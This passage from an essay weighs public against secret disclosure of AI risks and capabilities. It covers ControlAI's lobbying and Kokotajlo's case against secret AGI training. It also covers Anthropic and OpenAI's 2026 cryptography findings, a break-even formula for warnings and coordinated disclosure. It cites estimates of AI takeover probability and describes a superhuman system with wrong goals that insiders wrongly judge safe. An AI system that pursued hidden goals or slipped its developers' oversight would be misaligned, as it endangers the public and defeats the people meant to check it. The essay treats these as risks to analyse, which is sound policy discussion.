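A commenter on Alfour's essay was less impressed. Only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and the rest came from the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one had made a speech about superintelligence. A politician gives up almost nothing by signing a statement, so the signatures are weak evidence of how those MPs would vote on a law that cost companies money.

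In Karnofsky's story, a friend hears a warning and wants to race. ControlAI warned lawmakers about extinction, and most of them asked for rules instead. But British backbenchers can't build AGI, those who agreed to a briefing may already have been sympathetic, and any who left wanting Britain to go faster would not be among the 112. Officials in Washington would be a much harder test because they could act on a wish to go faster.

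Ngo has argued elsewhere that raising awareness backfires when campaigners bring no concrete proposals, because people respond by racing and founding new laboratories. Segerie partly agrees, but thinks campaigners now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of the EU's code of practice. A clear request gives an alarmed minister an alternative to racing, but the minister may still prefer to race.

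Leaving lawmakers uninformed could do enormous harm. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance that AI takes over at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does now. With a strong, enforced agreement between governments, he once put it at 7%, and more recently at about 19%. These are one researcher's guesses, and the reduction depends on governments choosing the agreement once they understand the stakes. The essay on the valley of doom casts doubt on whether they would.

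### Who knows when a company builds AGI in secret?

Silence also concentrates knowledge in the hands of those who already have it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made this argument in the project's 2025 piece *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a leading company typically has a new capability for three to nine months before telling the public. He expects the company to wait longer with AGI, and to use it in the meantime to automate its own research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, a harder race with competitors, and enemies who might shut them down.

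In that situation, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the most capable AI in the world was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously. They would consult few outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system with the wrong goals that its makers believe is safe. Even if the system did what it was meant to do, the executives and officials would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

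He used to favour secrecy because, like people worried about attention hazards, he thought announcing milestones makes rivals race harder. He now thinks rivals "will be racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that China's government will find out through spying whatever the American public knows. This applies the saturation argument to progress towards AGI instead of to the idea of AGI. His example is the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew about when most of Congress did not.

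Kokotajlo would still keep trained models out of terrorists' hands. But he wants companies to publish how capable their best internal systems are and why they think those systems are safe. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access, and let employees publicly criticise their company's safety case. He expects this to put ten to a thousand times more brainpower on the problem. He admits that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is not confident in his recommendations.

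One objection to openness is that it helps rivals. A commenter pointed out that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they may learn a good deal from a competitor's published results. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1-preview is at least partly an example.

Another participant answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening. The public doesn't, and without credible figures it can dismiss the whole subject as hype. On that view, the extra attention would come mostly from people who could never join the race but might demand a slowdown.

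"Roughly" may be too generous, since outsiders did not know how much OpenAI's pretraining had sped up until the company published the figures. Kokotajlo's proposal looks strongest for safety arguments and tests of what a model can do, because these help rivals less than training details do and outsiders need them to object.

### The missing papers that Flyorov noticed

The Manhattan Project also shows how silence can reveal a secret. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, and he wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and saw that the leading American and British researchers on fission had stopped publishing on the subject.

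Flyorov concluded that American physicists were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. The Americans had been withholding their papers since 1940, partly because Leo Szilard, who feared a German bomb, had asked them to. They had kept their results hidden, but a reader who knew the field could see that papers were missing.

His letter may not have changed much. Soviet spies had been passing on British documents about a bomb since the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's government had better evidence than a gap in the journals. Those documents probably did more than his letter to bring about the September 1942 order to resume work on uranium.

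The same silence may have done good elsewhere. Szilard also persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested less pure graphite, concluded that graphite would not work and relied on scarce heavy water. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Still, the silence hid a useful measurement from Germany, while letting an attentive Soviet reader infer that the subject was important.

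Silence is most revealing when it begins suddenly in a field where people used to publish freely. Nobody would have noticed the physicists' silence on fission if they had never published on it. Withholding one more training method reveals little about a company that routinely withholds them, but if a company stops reporting one kind of test result, people may wonder what it found.

### Two discoveries about encryption

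Late in 2026, Anthropic published a set of discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Within a few days of that, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about another set and kept the details from the public.

The published results concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems are so hard that cryptographers use them in post-quantum cryptography, a new kind of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. An unreleased Anthropic model found a quantum method of attacking some of these problems. Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The cryptographers published their conclusions the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

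They found that the attack is much less efficient than existing ones against the current American standards. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, and no existing machine could perform that many. The discovery matters in the longer term because, if engineers enlarged these systems in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel also expects somebody to improve the attack soon. The same work strengthened the case for a different family of lattice systems, whose grids have less internal structure.

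Defenders got specific advice from this. The panel told them to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics so that one discovery can't defeat them all. On 3 December NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The papers were public, so anyone who doubted the panel or NIST could read them.

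Attackers gained very little, because none of them can run the attack. Anthropic had made a similar choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attacks it described weakened a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and a cut-down version of a widely used cipher, but no system in use.

The unpublished findings are more alarming because they affect cryptography in use today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

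By then officials had already told the public part of the story. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

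According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance that came with the warning told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had never approved for such networks, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say anyone had broken them. An attacker could read the same list and wonder which methods the NSA had in mind.

People guessed at what they had not been told. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online speculation that AI had badly compromised or completely broken the main methods of internet encryption, and that banks might be days or weeks from disaster. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. By 5 December, a US official was reassuring Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026, *The world is not ending*) that people did not need to hoard food.

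Anthropic had published its lattice papers only two days before the official warning, so people confused the two discoveries, which made things worse. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had to explain that they were unrelated. His agency had learned of the unpublished discovery through classified channels. Whitehouse said it was new and valid but would not name the affected systems.

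The vague warning still helped defenders. The replacement systems use different mathematics and do not share the weakness, so an organisation can protect itself by switching to them without knowing what the weakness is. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that Britain's 2030 deadline for the most important systems was optional. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027. Each month of delay matters because, as the NSA pointed out, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and upgrading will not protect the data they already have.

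Without the details, defenders could not set priorities. A company that uses five encryption methods in a hundred products, for example, could not tell which to replace first. But publishing the details would also help every government that reads other countries' messages to start breaking the encryption long before most organisations could switch, so withholding the mathematics seems right. The officials could probably have prevented much of the panic by explaining on the first day that the two discoveries were separate and that the second did not affect the new standards.

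Even the vague version was an idea hazard, because every state with strong AI models could learn from it that there was something to find in today's cryptography and that AI could find it. Criminals are a smaller worry, since Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security". The states that could use the hint also had the most reason to be searching already.

### How much good must a warning do?

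The formula from the discussion of saturation counted the actors that a warning adds. A warning that also helps defenders pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of success by enough to cancel those newcomers:

break-even cut = extra actors ÷ (actors already acting + extra actors)

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 lower-tier actors already used the dangerous capability, and a public warning added 9. Suppose all 109 attackers have the same chance of success and do the same harm when they succeed. The warning then reduces total harm if it leads defenders to cut each attacker's chance of success by more than 9 ÷ 109, or about 8%. That seems easily achievable if the warning persuades banks to stop trusting voices.

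The answer depends heavily on how many attackers have already noticed the danger. If only 10 have, the warning adds 990 × 0.01 = 9.9, and defenders must cut the success rate by 9.9 ÷ 19.9, or about 50%, to offset this. If 500 have, it adds 5, and a cut of 1% is enough. Silence therefore makes most sense when almost nobody has spotted the danger, and almost no sense once half of the attackers are exploiting it. Nobody can observe this number directly, just as nobody can count the gangs that never think to use a tool, and defenders may think a danger is obscure only because they have not caught anyone yet.

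Defenders also need time to change their habits. Suppose they take six months, and the capability stays useful for two years. For the first six months there are more attackers and no better defences, so the required cut rises from about 8% to 11% (9 ÷ 109 × 2 ÷ 1.5). If defenders need 18 months, it rises to 33%.

But the nine newcomers might have found the idea without help. If they would have found it after two years and the capability stays useful for ten, the warning accounts for only 18 of the 1,090 actor-years, and the break-even cut falls to under 2%.

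The formula leaves out several things. Attackers who get the idea from a warning may be less skilled than those who thought of it themselves, or they may include the one group willing to kill thousands. Attackers who meet better defences may switch to victims who never heard the warning. Precautions cost money, and false alarms make people ignore the next warning. Above all, the formula assumes that defenders can act on the warning. If a new germ weapon had no vaccine and nobody could detect it in time, a public warning would not lower any attacker's success rate, and any extra attackers would only add to the harm.

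It also fits AGI developers poorly, because they are not attackers whom others could defend against. A warning about AGI helps by changing what developers and governments choose to do, and no one has a reliable estimate of that effect.

### Telling the defenders first

A warning can be private at first. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos by giving selected companies early access. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla then repaired.

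The same 1,000 actors illustrate the appeal of a private warning. Suppose a public warning cuts every attacker's chance of success by 20%, while a private one reaches only half the defenders and cuts it by 10%, but adds no attackers. The table gives the remaining harm as the equivalent number of attackers facing no new defences.

| Already acting | Silence | Private warning | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|
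| 10 | 10 | 9 | about 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | about 87 |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 404 |

Private warning is best when few attackers have noticed, and public warning is best when many have. In between, the two work about equally well, and a private warning followed by a public one should do better than either alone, because many defenders will have prepared before the new attackers arrive.

Private warnings can leak, though. With 10 attackers already acting, a leak could add as many as 9.9 more, so a chance of leaking above about 11% would cancel the benefit of warning anyone. This slightly understates the value of private warnings, since a leak would also alert more defenders. Telling 40 large companies carries less risk than telling every hospital, but it also protects fewer people. The first to hear also tend to be already powerful, so Kokotajlo's complaint applies here too, on a smaller scale.

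A private warning also puts less pressure on its recipients. In Arora and Telang's study, vendors fixed flaws much faster once the flaws were public, and Project Zero gets results partly because everyone knows when it will publish. Anthropic's lattice papers had a known publication date, two weeks after the cryptographers saw them. The companies have announced no date for the weaknesses in current encryption, and one would be hard to choose because some organisations will need years to replace their systems.

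Governments are awkward partners in deciding what to disclose. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses to stay secret. In this case it has urged people to abandon the affected kind of encryption, which would also make the weakness useless to its own codebreakers. But outsiders can't check how it makes these decisions, and when asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA.

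Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody can fix the problem and wants to, as when a browser company learns of a security flaw in its browser. But a government that hears privately that a company is close to AGI may want the system for itself, and the people who might have objected will not know what is happening.
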